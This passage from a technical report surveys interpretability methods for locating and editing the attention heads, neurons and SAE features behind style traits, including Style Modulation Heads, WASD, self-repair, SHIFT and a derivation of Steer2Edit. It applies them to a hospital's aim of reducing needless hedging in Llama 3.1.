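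The choice of what to score also affects where the circuit seems to be. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) applied integrated gradients to subject-verb agreement and found much sparser circuits when scoring individual neuron activations than when scoring MLP outputs. The top neuron activations were spread fairly evenly across the model's layers, whereas the top MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two. An engineer looking for the components that carry formality could therefore conclude that they are near the end of the model because they scored MLP outputs.

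### Style Modulation Heads

*Steering at the Source* searched for Style Modulation Heads across six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and a defeatist persona called "loser". For each trait, the team wrote five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions) or took them from earlier work. One prompt in each pair was meant to induce the trait and the other to suppress it. Combining these prompts with 20 questions gave 200 samples per trait. The trait vector was the difference between the average activations over the response tokens under the inducing and suppressing prompts.

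They computed this vector at the input and output of every attention and MLP block and compared its direction across layers. In the residual stream, the direction changed sharply at one attention layer (20 in Qwen2.5-7B, 14 in Llama-3.1-8B) and then stayed nearly constant. When they steered at the output of each block in turn, the same attention layers worked best, except for hallucination in Qwen, where layer 19 worked best. Steering the MLP outputs had little effect.

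To find the heads within the layer, they scored each head $i$ by

$$s_i = \left\langle f(o_i)\, W_i^{O},\; f(\mathrm{MHA}) \right\rangle,$$

where $f$ takes the difference of averages, $o_i$ is the head's output, $W_i^{O}$ is its output matrix, and $\mathrm{MHA}$ is the combined output of all the layer's heads. A head scores highly if it writes a large contribution in the trait's direction. Because the heads' contributions sum to the layer's vector, their scores sum to that vector's squared length, and a head that pushes the other way gets a negative score. The calculation needs no interventions, but on its own it measures only what a head writes.

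Heads 3, 5 and 28 stood out in Qwen, and heads 24, 30 and 32 in Llama. The steering setup for Llama also lists a head 0, but a layer with 32 heads can't have both a head 0 and a head 32, so anyone reusing these numbers should recompute them. The team steered these heads one at a time, and also tested whether high-scoring heads control personas by setting them to zero. In Qwen, doing this in layers 20, 15 and 19 made prompted personas fade sharply, while removing random heads did not. Because that ablation covered three layers, it doesn't show that the three heads in layer 20 produce a persona by themselves.

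The main practical claim is about coherence. GPT-4.1-mini rated each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The summary score averages the best trait results attainable at coherence levels from 80 upward. Higher scores are better in every column, including those for suppression.

| Where the steering acts | Humour added, Qwen | Hallucination added, Llama | "Loser" added, Llama | Humour suppressed, Llama | "Loser" suppressed, Llama |
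|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP | 17.8 | 26.4 | 40.4 | 40.7 | 63.6 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 | 56.3 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 94.1 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 | 36.3 | 50.6 | 89.1 | 95.3 |
| Three heads | 60.7 | 38.5 | 53.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Three heads plus opposing heads | 41.1 | 25.9 | 43.3 | 88.7 | 77.7 |

Steering the three heads worked best in 11 of 12 conditions for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. The exceptions in Llama were adding evil, sycophancy and hallucination, where steering the stream just after attention worked best. The size of the heads' advantage also depends on the baseline. For suppressing humour in Llama, steering the heads scored 59 points better than steering the stream after the MLP, but only 6 points better than steering it after attention. Much of the 59-point gain therefore came from steering at a better point in the stream,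 which doesn't require selecting any heads. For adding humour in Qwen, however, steering the heads was much better than every alternative.

Coherence should be measured separately because it can collapse while scores on ordinary ability tests barely change. In one example, Qwen answered a question about recycling under a humorous prompt while the team steered the residual stream. Coherence fell from 78.3 without steering to 45.6 at a strength of 1.0 and 0.3 at 2.5, where the answer was mostly the word "like". Yet scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, generally moved by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths that made the text incoherent. Three people agreed with the judge model on about 92% of paired comparisons, but these were easy because each set a high-scoring answer against a low-scoring one.

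None of the six traits is formality or hedging, but two come close. The prompts for suppressing passion ask for "clinical, impersonal diction" and a calm, restrained tone, which describes formal writing fairly well, so the same heads plausibly affect register. Hallucination is the trait nearest to hedging, because its prompts contrast inventing precise details with admitting uncertainty. The Qwen experiments used different heads for this trait (8, 9 and 11 in layer 19) than for the others, while the Llama experiments used the same three heads for all six. The evidence is therefore mixed, and the hospital shouldn't assume that one set of heads controls both formality and hedging.

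The effective layers looked more spread out in larger models. In Gemma 3 12B, effective attention layers were scattered from layer 18 to layer 28. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, layers 27, 32 and 39 all worked, and the best one depended on the trait. Both models still had a few high-scoring heads within a layer. An edit for a larger model may therefore have to cover several layers.

### Neurons and features for formality

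In an earlier study, *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*, Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024) searched directly for formality neurons by feeding formal and informal text from GYAFC to the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3. For each style, they selected the most active neurons among those with positive activations, with a cut-off somewhere between 500 and 10,000. They then discarded any neuron that appeared on both lists. This step matters because the lists can overlap heavily. With an earlier selection method, nearly 95% of the neurons for Democratic and Republican text were the same.

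To test the neurons, they set one or both groups to zero while asking the model to rewrite sentences in the other style. A classifier measured the share of outputs in the target style. They used GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is, as a proxy for fluency (lower is better).

| Neurons switched off | Informal to formal: accuracy (%) | Perplexity | Formal to informal: accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
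|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 92.5 | 11.2 | 87.7 |
| Source style | 80.5 | 104.2 | 13.6 | 96.8 |
| Target style | 76.3 | 113.1 | 8.5 | 106.2 |
| Both | 78.4 | 108.2 | 9.3 | 100.8 |

As expected, switching off the source style's neurons helped and switching off the target style's neurons hurt. But the gain toward formal writing was only half a percentage point, and perplexity rose by about 13%. The comparison didn't include switching off random neurons, so the loss of fluency could come from removing that many neurons, whichever they are. Lai and colleagues added a decoding method to repair the fluency, so the complete system is more than a sparse edit.

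Most of the style neurons identified were in the last few layers, especially the final one. Neurons so close to the output may mostly promote particular words, which would make them useful for swapping "gonna" for "going to" but less useful for changing how a paragraph is organised.

Later work on formality moved from neurons to SAE features. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) identified features for informal register in English, Hebrew and Russian, then steered with them while the model wrote. Steering in the negative direction produced more formal text, and the effect carried over to six languages that the search hadn't used. This is better evidence of control than Lai and colleagues had, since formality followed the steering strength in both directions. However, the main measure was the correlation between steering strength and GPT-4o-mini's formality score. A high correlation shows that formality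 changes steadily, but gives little indication of how much it changes. Anyone editing the circuit would still need to find the heads and neurons that write these features.

### Contrastive Neuron Attribution and WASD

Contrastive Neuron Attribution, a 2026 method from Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience*, ranks individual MLP neurons by how much their activations differ between contrasting prompts. In some cases eight pairs of prompts were enough. The published results concern refusal, so they don't show whether the method can find neurons that affect style. Switching the selected neurons off left MMLU scores unchanged, but amplifying them lowered the quality of the text, and Nous Research considers the difference unexplained. If the same pattern held for formality, it would be better to weaken the neurons that make text informal than to strengthen those that make it formal, although Lai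 and colleagues' results suggest that weakening also has drawbacks.

Liga applied a similar ranking to the stance a model takes in moral and legal judgements, a behaviour nearer to style. In a pilot on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, steering only the neurons with the greatest contrast at the last token shifted the stance, and reversing the sign of the steering reversed the shift. An engineer could run the same reversal test on formality neurons.

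Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, looked for a set of neurons sufficient to produce a given output. They made small changes to a prompt and used Circuit Tracer, an existing attribution tool, to rank neurons by their contribution to the next token. They then added neurons one at a time, fixing each at a chosen activation and keeping it only if the model gave the original output for more of the changed prompts. They stopped when the model did so for at least 90% of those prompts. Finally, they removed any neurons the set didn't need.

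On sentiment classification with Gemma-2-2B, sets averaging 1.5 neurons preserved the output 91.9% of the time. Fixing Circuit Tracer's three highest-ranked neurons preserved it 46.4% of the time, and fixing its top ten, 31.0%. A neuron's large contribution is therefore a poor guide to whether it will control the output. These "neurons" belong to a substitute network that Circuit Tracer uses to imitate the model, so they are closer to SAE features than to the MLP neurons that a weight edit would change.

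The strength of the intervention also limits what the result means. WASD fixed each neuron at 6.5 times its highest activation on the changed prompts. Forcing a neuron that far outside its usual range may make the model produce a word that the neuron has little to do with in normal use. Yu, Liu and colleagues warn that too large a multiplier reduces the method to finding the output that a single neuron most strongly promotes.

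Their style-like example makes the model answer in Chinese when the prompt is in English. A second model checks whether each output meets this requirement, and the search looks for neurons that guarantee it will. Fixing those neurons produced Chinese consistently, whereas fixing Circuit Tracer's top five often left the text in English or made it incoherent. The second model could judge formality instead, but formality is a matter of degree, so an engineer would have to choose a cut-off. Neurons that push every sentence past it might make the text far more formal than intended.

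## Checking whether a few components are enough

Suppose the hospital's search finds ten attention heads, and removing all ten makes the model hedge less. That result alone doesn't justify editing them, because removing any ten heads might have the same effect. The ten might also matter only for the kinds of question used in the search, or other components might compensate for their removal. Researchers have tested for all three problems, and several carefully chosen sets of components have done badly.

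### Tests to run before editing

One basic check is how much of the behaviour a set can produce by itself. The engineer keeps the set $C$ working and replaces every other component's output with its average. If $M$ is the hedging score, the share of the behaviour that remains is

$$F(C) = \frac{M(C) - M(\varnothing)}{M(\text{full}) - M(\varnothing)},$$

where $M(\text{full})$ is the score of the intact model and $M(\varnothing)$ is the score with every component averaged. Researchers call this share faithfulness. If the intact model scores 3, the fully averaged model scores 0 and the ten heads alone score 2.4, the faithfulness is 0.8.

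The reverse check removes the set and leaves everything else running. If the hedging score then fell only from 3 to 2, the other components could produce two-thirds of the hedging without the ten heads. Both results can be true of the same set, because a model can have more than one way to produce a behaviour. The reverse check is the main one for an edit that reduces hedging. An edit that adds formality could work even if other components can also produce it.

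The engineer should then compare the chosen set of heads with many random sets containing equally many heads. The random heads should come from the same layers and have outputs of similar size, since a large output near the end of the model can change the wording regardless of what information it carries. If $b$ out of $N$ random sets do at least as well as the chosen one, the probability of such a result by luck is about $(b+1)/(N+1)$. If none of 99 random sets does as well, that probability is about 1%.

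*Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* tested four heads in GPT-2 that link verbs to their subjects by forcing them to attend to the wrong noun in 48 sentences. In "The flower by the bed is", for example, they could attend only to "bed". If these heads determined which noun the model treats as the subject, the model should now prefer "made" to "blooming" as the next word. On a scale where 1 means the model treats the correct noun as the subject and 0 means it treats the wrong noun as the subject, the average fell only from 0.94 to 0.72.

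The result of the comparison with random heads depended on the measure. Random sets had a larger effect than the syntax heads in 12.3% of resamplings when the effect was measured on the two candidate words, and in 3.5% when it was measured on the probabilities of all possible next words. With the usual 5% cut-off, the syntax heads fail by the first measure and pass by the second. Anyone testing heads for hedging should therefore choose the measure in advance, to avoid the temptation to report whichever one worked.

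The set also has to work on new prompts. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B yes-or-no questions about sums and had it write out several lines of working before answering. They trained a linear readout on the model's activations to predict which answer it was leaning toward. When they trained and tested the readout on one prompt format, its predictions correlated with the model's actual leaning at 0.95. When they trained it on other formats and tested it on that one, the correlation fell to 0.44. Training on all the formats brought it back to 0.95. The hospital should search for components using several styles of question and reserve at least one other style, such as requests for discharge instructions, for the final test.

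### Self-repair

Self-repair is the tendency of later layers to compensate for a removed component. It happens while the model processes the same prompt, without further training. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) came across it in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found three heads that copy "Mary" into the prediction. Removing all three reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before took over the copying.

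To see how much a model repairs, let $D$ be the amount that a head adds directly to the score of a word, and let $T$ be the amount by which the score falls when the head is gone. The repaired share is

$$R = 1 - \frac{T}{D}.$$

If a head adds 2 points to the score for "may" and removing it lowers that score by only 0.5, the rest of the model has compensated for 75% of the loss.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from models of several families and measured the effects on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete, varied greatly from one prompt to the next, and sometimes overshot. Part of it happens because a model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before converting it into word probabilities. Removing a head's output can make the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything left. This alone could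 restore up to 30% of the lost effect. They also found small groups of neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and stop doing so when the head is gone.

Hedging seems prone to self-repair because there are many ways to word the same caution. If the hospital removes a head that promotes "may", other heads could still promote "can" or "in some cases". To check, the engineer can remove the ten heads and repeat the search on the modified model. If a new group of heads now has a large effect, the original ten weren't enough.

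Removing heads in groups also helps, since redundant heads can hide each other's effects. Because repair varies between prompts, the engineer should look at individual questions as well as the average. Hedging could fall on average even if every hedge came back on some group of questions.

Other components could partly offset an edit that strengthens a component, too. If some neurons normally cancel part of a head's output, doubling that output to make the text more formal might make them cancel more of it. Rushing and Nanda studied removal, so this is only a possibility, but it is one reason to measure formality in the finished text instead of calculating it from the edited head's output.

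### High rankings without control

Zhang and colleagues also looked for heads that control the model's answer. They ranked all the attention heads by how well each head's output predicted whether the model was leaning toward yes or no. In the main format, the best head's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the model's leaning. They then pushed the top heads' outputs in the direction that the readout had found, and did the same with random heads, using a direction fitted to each. The table gives the resulting change in the log-odds between yes and no.

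| Intervention | Mean shift | Median shift | Cases that moved as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top heads, fitted direction | 0.026 | 0.026 | 59.7% |
| Random heads, fitted direction | 0.070 | 0.025 | 63.4% |
| Top heads, random direction | −0.020 | −0.002 | 48.8% |

The random heads did at least as well as the top ones. The direction mattered, since pushing the top heads in a random direction had no useful effect, but the choice of heads made no consistent difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that information about the answer is spread across many heads.

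They call the experiment exploratory, and the model's answers were hard to move by any method. Even steering the whole residual stream at the greatest strength they tried shifted the log-odds by only 0.115 on average, while the typical gap between yes and no was about 2.58. The result is also stronger evidence against ranking heads by what they reveal than against ranking them by the effect of removing them. For hedging, a random control should therefore include a direction fitted to each random head. Otherwise the chosen heads might do better only because they had the better direction.

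Ranking components by how much damage their removal causes can also be misleading. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found this problem with the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In many models, a few activations are so large that a single direction accounts for nearly all the variation in the residual stream. An SAE has to rebuild that direction, and it can do so with many different combinations of features whose other effects cancel out. Removing one of these features disrupts the cancellation and harms the model's predictions, so the feature looks important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match when Delisle and Tan retrained the SAE from a different random start. In the models most affected, about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features would have had no match.

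Their correction leaves the autoencoder unchanged and removes from the ranking every feature that aligns even slightly with the dominant direction. This excludes less than 4% of the features. Of the 50 most important remaining features, 77.5% to 96% recur in another training run. They also tried retraining the autoencoder after removing the dominant direction from its input.

To see whether the better rankings led to better control, they chose five of the top 50 features and tried to make the model switch between "is" and "are". An attempt counted as a success only if the model switched when the subject changed and didn't switch when some other noun changed.

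| Model | Original ranking | Corrected ranking | Retrained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64–65% | 64–65% | 64–65% |

Five features were therefore usually enough in only one of the four models, even for a choice between two words. Formality involves many more choices, so five features would probably do worse. Gemma's dominant direction accounts for less of the variation than those of the other three models, which may be why its original ranking needed no correction. But this can't fully explain the difference between the models, since Qwen's success rate stayed below 5% after the correction.

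The hospital can borrow two checks from this experiment. It should repeat the search with a fresh sample of questions, or a second autoencoder if it uses SAE features, and be suspicious of components that appear only once. It should also test the edit on pairs of questions, counting a pair as a success if the edit removes the hedge where the evidence is clear and keeps it where the evidence is mixed.

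### Where a behaviour is and where to edit it

Knowing where a behaviour arises may not indicate the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed this for facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They measured how much each layer of GPT-J contributed to recalling each fact, using the method of Meng and colleagues, which adds noise and then restores internal states. They then edited the fact at different MLP layers and recorded how well each edit worked. The measurements gave essentially no information about which layer was best for replacing an old fact with a new one.

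They also tried other versions of the task, such as erasing a fact or amplifying it. The tracing results were related to the edit's success in only one version, and even there, which layer was edited predicted success far better.

A layer that plays no part in recalling a fact could still be a good place to insert its replacement. Tracing is used to locate the places that carry a fact the model already has, whereas editing requires a place from which new information will reach the output. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a later layer can overwrite what an earlier one wrote.

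Similarly, the components that make a model formal when a prompt asks for formal text may not be the best ones to edit to make it formal all the time. The Style Modulation Heads are evidence against this, since for persona traits the heads that the search picked out were usually the best place to steer. It makes sense to try edits in several places, including some that the search didn't select, and choose between them using the tuning questions.

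Reducing hedging may be more like erasing something than replacing it, so the result for replacing facts doesn't apply directly. But a successful edit to the ten heads wouldn't prove that hedging is located in them, and editing them could fail even if it is.

Editing faces a different difficulty when the desired behaviour depends on judgement. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to edit Llama-3.1-8B to score business proposals as a particular expert had. They worked with nine experts and six qualities, such as technical validity and innovativeness. They used AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME and MEMIT that limits how much each edit disturbs the model's stored knowledge.

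The edited models gave exactly the expert's score 27.9% of the time, compared with 17.9% before. Errors of two points or more fell from 54.3% to 41.6%. Averaged across the nine experts, the rate of exact matches was 29.4% with editing, 27.1% with examples in the prompt, and 33.3% with fine-tuning (further training on the expert's scores). Editing was clearly better than examples for five experts and clearly worse for three.

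More information often made the edits worse. Adding the expert's own description of the scoring criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine. The choice of example also mattered. The average gain from a single edit ranged from 2.5 to 8.0 points, depending on which proposal the team used. The first edit improved results the most, and after the sixth the results only fluctuated.

The experts' inconsistency was part of the problem. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same. All the percentages reported for this check are multiples of 12.5%, so the sample may have been very small.

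Lin and colleagues didn't test which components matter, so their results are at most indirect evidence about whether judgement is localised. The differences between the six qualities are more useful here. Accuracy on technical validity rose from 18.2% to as much as 44.5%, while accuracy on innovativeness rose from 1.2% to only 6.6%. They think this is because a proposal's text contains most of what a reader needs to assess technical validity, whereas assessing innovativeness requires knowledge of what already exists.

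A reader can judge formality from the text alone, as with technical validity. Whether a medical claim needs a hedge depends on the evidence behind it, so judging that is more like judging innovativeness. Deleting hedges should therefore be much easier than deleting only the needless ones. The hospital should also ask its staff to mark the same answers twice, some weeks apart, to see whether they mark the same hedges as needless both times. If they don't, no edit can match their judgement closely.

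### Removing a classifier's unwanted cue

The best-known success with small sets of features comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025). They trained a classifier on a language model's activations to tell nurses from professors using short biographies. Every nurse in the training data was a woman and every professor was a man, so the classifier could do well by detecting gender. On biographies where gender and profession were unrelated, the classifier was right about 62% of the time.

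Their procedure, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), first finds the SAE features that most affect the classifier's output. A person then looks at the text that activates each feature and marks those irrelevant to the task, such as a feature for female pronouns. The procedure then sets the marked features to zero. This raised accuracy on the mixed biographies to about 88%, and retraining the classifier with those features off raised it to about 93%. A classifier trained on balanced data did no better. Removing random features had no effect, so SHIFT passes the test that the top heads of Zhang and colleagues failed.

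A comparable edit to neurons reached only about 76%, even though the team used the balanced biographies to choose which neurons to remove. This is discouraging for engineers who want to edit neurons directly. More recently, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* gives more reason for hope, reporting that MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as those made of SAE features. But SHIFT depends on a person being able to tell what each neuron does, which sparsity doesn't guarantee.

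That human step makes the method attractive for reducing hedging. Someone at the hospital could look through the features that promote "may" and separate those that respond to conflicting evidence from those that add a disclaimer to everything. Switching off only the second group would come much closer to the staff's goal than reducing all hedging.

However, the classifier makes one decision per biography, whereas a hedging edit has to work at every word of a long answer. Features that look irrelevant to nursing can also be useful elsewhere. A single-task classifier can work without them, but the hospital's model still has to use the right pronouns for patients.

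### Models trained to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained models whose circuits are small to begin with. On simple Python tasks, their weight-sparse models had circuits about sixteen times smaller than those of dense models that predicted text equally well. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, two MLP neurons in the first layer detected the opening mark and distinguished single from double, and part of one attention head in a later layer copied that information to the end of the string.

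These models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. Making the weights sparser lowers ability at a given size. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues hadn't managed to keep the circuits easy to understand beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, compared with about 8 billion weights in Llama 3.1 8B.

They also trained a sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model at each layer. When they changed one unit in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model's output moved in the expected direction on some simple tasks. They describe these results as preliminary.

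These results don't bear directly on hedging, since the models were trained on code, but they do show that a behaviour can have a very small circuit when training forces the model to be sparse. An ordinary model is trained without that constraint and could spread the same behaviour over many more components. Even a working bridge between the sparse and dense models wouldn't give the hospital a sparse edit, because a change to one unit in the sparse model translates into a change across many dimensions of the dense model's residual stream, which is much more like a steering vector.

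### Does each neuron have one main job?

In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued against the view that a typical neuron in an ordinary dense model responds to several unrelated things. Most researchers had believed this for years, reasoning that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, and Cammarata had helped to establish the view. If he is now right, neuron edits would look more promising. The newsletter thezvi quotes the essay at length.

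His main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. It separately counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation, which he calls poles. Roughly 90% of the poles had one main function, often with small related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

Cammarata thinks that many neurons only seemed to mix unrelated concepts because researchers described them with the wrong concept. A famous neuron in an image model responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and he now says that it detects V shapes. In a language model, he found a neuron that first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". He calls this recursive generalisation. According to Hyperdimensional, another newsletter, he has also stopped thinking of neurons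 as standing for nouns and sees them more as gates that control which information passes through a region of the network.

The size of the improvement is hard to judge. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. But the earlier figure counted neurons only if a short explanation written by GPT-4 accounted for more than half of the variation in their activations, which is a stricter standard than having one main meaning. The 90% figure is for a different and much larger model, so thezvi warns against comparing it directly with the 1.7%.

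Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the self-repair study, is also unconvinced. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and several of its examples still mix unrelated things. He also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does, because neurons may have different effects in combination. The technical paper that should allow others to check the audit hasn't appeared yet.

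If Cammarata is right, an engineer could read descriptions of the neurons that promote hedging and edit the ones that produce needless disclaimers, much as SHIFT does with SAE features. He says neurons for feelings and social cues are among the most common his team has found, so neurons for caution or politeness are quite plausible. Side effects should also be easier to foresee if most neurons do only one thing.

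But even if a neuron has only one function, hundreds of others can have the same one. If only one neuron in a thousand contributed to hedging in Llama 3.1 8B, that would still be about 459 neurons. Cammarata also says that larger models learn narrower neurons. In a large model, caution about drug interactions and caution about disagreeing with a doctor might therefore involve different neurons. An edit could then remove one kind of hedging and keep the other, but reducing hedging in general would require changing more neurons.

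## Writing the edit into the model

Once the hospital has chosen which components to change, it can turn each one up, down or off, change only the part of its output that affects hedging, or retrain selected weights on examples. The choice affects which side effects to expect, and some changes can't be written into the model's existing weights.

### Forms of edit

The simplest edit scales a component. If a neuron with activation $a(x)$ adds $a(x)\,d$ to the residual stream, replacing its direction $d$ with $cd$ multiplies that contribution by $c$, or removes it if $c$ is zero. For an attention head, the engineer scales the output matrix. Scaling affects everything the component writes, so if a head promotes both cautious wording and a polite tone, halving its output weakens both.

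In many current models, a neuron's activation is itself a product:

$$a(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_g^{\top} x)\,(w_u^{\top} x).$$

SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs, so $w_g$ works as a gate. Multiplying $w_u$ by $c$ has the same effect as multiplying $d$ by $c$, whereas changing $w_g$ alters which inputs activate the neuron. When the agent in *Scalpel and Brush* prunes a neuron, it zeroes all three sets of weights, or 4,608 numbers in a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Zeroing $d$ alone would also remove the neuron's effect, but zeroing all three lets an engineer delete the neuron and make the model smaller.

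A rank-one edit, $\Delta W = \lambda u k^{\top}$, can be more selective than scaling because it shifts the output along only one direction. The hospital could weaken the head's push toward hedging and keep its polite tone, provided the two directions are at right angles. The edit can also make a component write in a direction it never used before, which scaling can't do.

With restricted training, the engineer chooses which weights may change, and training determines how they change. A mask $\Pi$ contains a 1 for each weight that may change and a 0 for every other weight. Before every training step, the software multiplies the gradient by the mask, so the weights marked 0 stay exactly as they were. This method can produce changes that no formula would give, but it needs example answers, and the result has no simple description.

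| Edit | Weights changed in Llama 3.1 8B | What the engineer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Scale or silence one neuron | 4,096 | One number |
| Scale or silence one head | 524,288 | One number |
| Rank-one edit of one head | 524,288 | Two directions and a strength |
| Training restricted to a fifth of the MLP output channels | About 364 million | Examples of the behaviour and its opposite |

### What existing weights can store

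Suppose an engineer wants a neuron to add an extra vector $r$ to the stream in proportion to its activation. The total contribution becomes

$$a(x)\,d + a(x)\,r = a(x)\,(d + r),$$

so replacing $d$ with $d + r$ is enough. The same works for a head. If its output matrix $W$ reads a vector $h$ and the engineer wants to add $Mh$, the new matrix is $W + M$. Any change proportional to an existing activation folds into the weights this way, and the edited model keeps its original shape.

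An engineer can't fold a constant push $r$ into a weight matrix, because the change $\Delta W$ would have to satisfy $\Delta W h = r$ on every input, and doubling $h$ doubles $\Delta W h$ while $r$ has to stay the same. This would work only with an activation that never varied. The usual solution is to add a bias, as Li and colleagues suggested for their truthfulness vectors. The Llama models have no bias on the matrices that write to the stream, so an engineer would have to add one and run the model in software that supports it. The alternative is a runtime hook, code that intercepts the vector at a chosen layer while the model runs.

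Steering that depends on a test also needs a hook. For example, Ji and colleagues set their steering strength by comparing two measures of uncertainty and clipping the result, which a fixed matrix cannot do.

Mean ablation replaces a head's output with a constant, which the head's own weights can't store. If an engineer finds ten heads by mean ablation and then sets their output matrices to zero, that is a different change from the one tested, so the hospital should test it separately.

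Rounding can also alter an edit. *Scalpel and Brush* adds each edit at high precision and then stores the weights in bf16, a format with only two or three significant digits. A change smaller than about 0.2% of a weight disappears. If a small surviving change alters one word, everything the model writes afterwards may differ. The engineer should therefore run the final tests on the saved model.

### Deriving Steer2Edit

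Sun and colleagues' Steer2Edit turns a steering vector into a rank-one edit for every head and neuron, many of them zero. To use it, the hospital would collect direct answers and needlessly hedged ones. In each layer, subtracting the attention block's average output on the hedged answers from its average output on the direct ones gives a vector $v$ that points toward direct wording. The MLP block gets its own vector in the same way.

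Each component has an output matrix $W$ and an input $h$. The method chooses the output direction $u$ first. The edit should change the output only along $v$, so it must have no effect along any direction $z$ at right angles to $v$. That effect is

$$z^{\top} \Delta W h = \lambda\,(z^{\top} u)(k^{\top} h).$$

For this to be zero on every input, $z^{\top} u$ must be zero for every such $z$. So $u$ has to lie along $v$, and the method uses $\hat v$, which is $v$ scaled to length 1.

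Next comes the input direction $k$, which determines the inputs that trigger the edit. The component already writes some amount along $v$, given by $s(h) = v^{\top} W h$, and this varies with the input. Sun and colleagues want the edit to be strong where $s(h)$ is strong, so they choose the $k$ that makes the edit's effect correlate as closely as possible with $s(h)$. Since $s(h)$ equals $(W^{\top} v)^{\top} h$, taking $k$ along $W^{\top} v$ makes the two exactly proportional:

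$$\hat k = \frac{W^{\top} v}{\lVert W^{\top} v \rVert}.$$

Putting these two directions into the edit gives

$$W + \Delta W = \left(I + \frac{\lambda}{\lVert W^{\top} \hat v \rVert}\, \hat v \hat v^{\top}\right) W.$$

The edit therefore multiplies the part of the component's output along $v$ by $1 + \lambda / \lVert W^{\top} \hat v \rVert$ and leaves the rest unchanged.

The third step scores each component by the cosine of the angle between $v$ and the component's average output. With $\mu$ as the average input,

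$$g = \cos(v, W\mu) = \frac{v^{\top} W \mu}{\lVert v \rVert\, \lVert W \mu \rVert}.$$

A score near 1 means the component usually writes toward direct wording, a score near $-1$ means it usually writes toward hedging, and a score near 0 means it does neither. Dividing by the lengths keeps layers that write much larger vectors than others from dominating the ranking.

Finally, the method chooses all the strengths together by maximising

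$$\sum_i g_i \lambda_i - \rho \left( \alpha \sum_i |\lambda_i| + \frac{1-\alpha}{2} \sum_i \lambda_i^2 \right).$$

The first sum rewards large edits to components with large scores. The penalty on $|\lambda_i|$ drives weak edits to exactly zero, and the penalty on $\lambda_i^2$ keeps the others from growing without limit. The setting $\rho$ controls the total penalty, and $\alpha$ divides it between the two parts.

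No term involves two components, so each strength has its own solution. For a positive $\lambda$, the slope of the expression is $g - \rho\alpha - \rho(1-\alpha)\lambda$. Setting this to zero gives $\lambda = (g - \rho\alpha)/(\rho(1-\alpha))$, which is positive only if $g$ exceeds $\rho\alpha$. Negative scores work the same way in reverse, and anything in between gets zero. The complete formula is known as a soft-threshold rule:

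$$\lambda = \mathrm{sign}(g)\, \frac{\max(|g| - \rho\alpha,\; 0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the cut-off $\rho\alpha$ is 0.1, and so is the denominator. Four components might then come out as follows:

| Score $g$ | Calculation | Strength $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.10 | 2.0 |
| 0.12 | (0.12 − 0.10) / 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | Below the cut-off | 0 |
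| −0.25 | −(0.25 − 0.10) / 0.10 | −1.5 |

The first component's score is 2.5 times the second's, but its edit is ten times as strong. The last component writes toward hedging. If its $\lVert W^{\top} \hat v \rVert$ is 4, a strength of −1.5 multiplies its contribution to hedging by 0.625. If it is only 1, the factor is −0.5, and the component now reduces hedging. An engineer who expects a negative strength only to weaken a component should check this factor.

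The proportional design has a drawback for the hospital. The edit removes the most from a component on the answers where that component pushes hardest toward hedging. Llama 3.1's heavier hedging on wrong answers suggests that these may be the answers that most need a hedge. Steer2Edit cannot separate needless hedges from useful ones unless the examples used to build $v$ do.

### What the edits achieved

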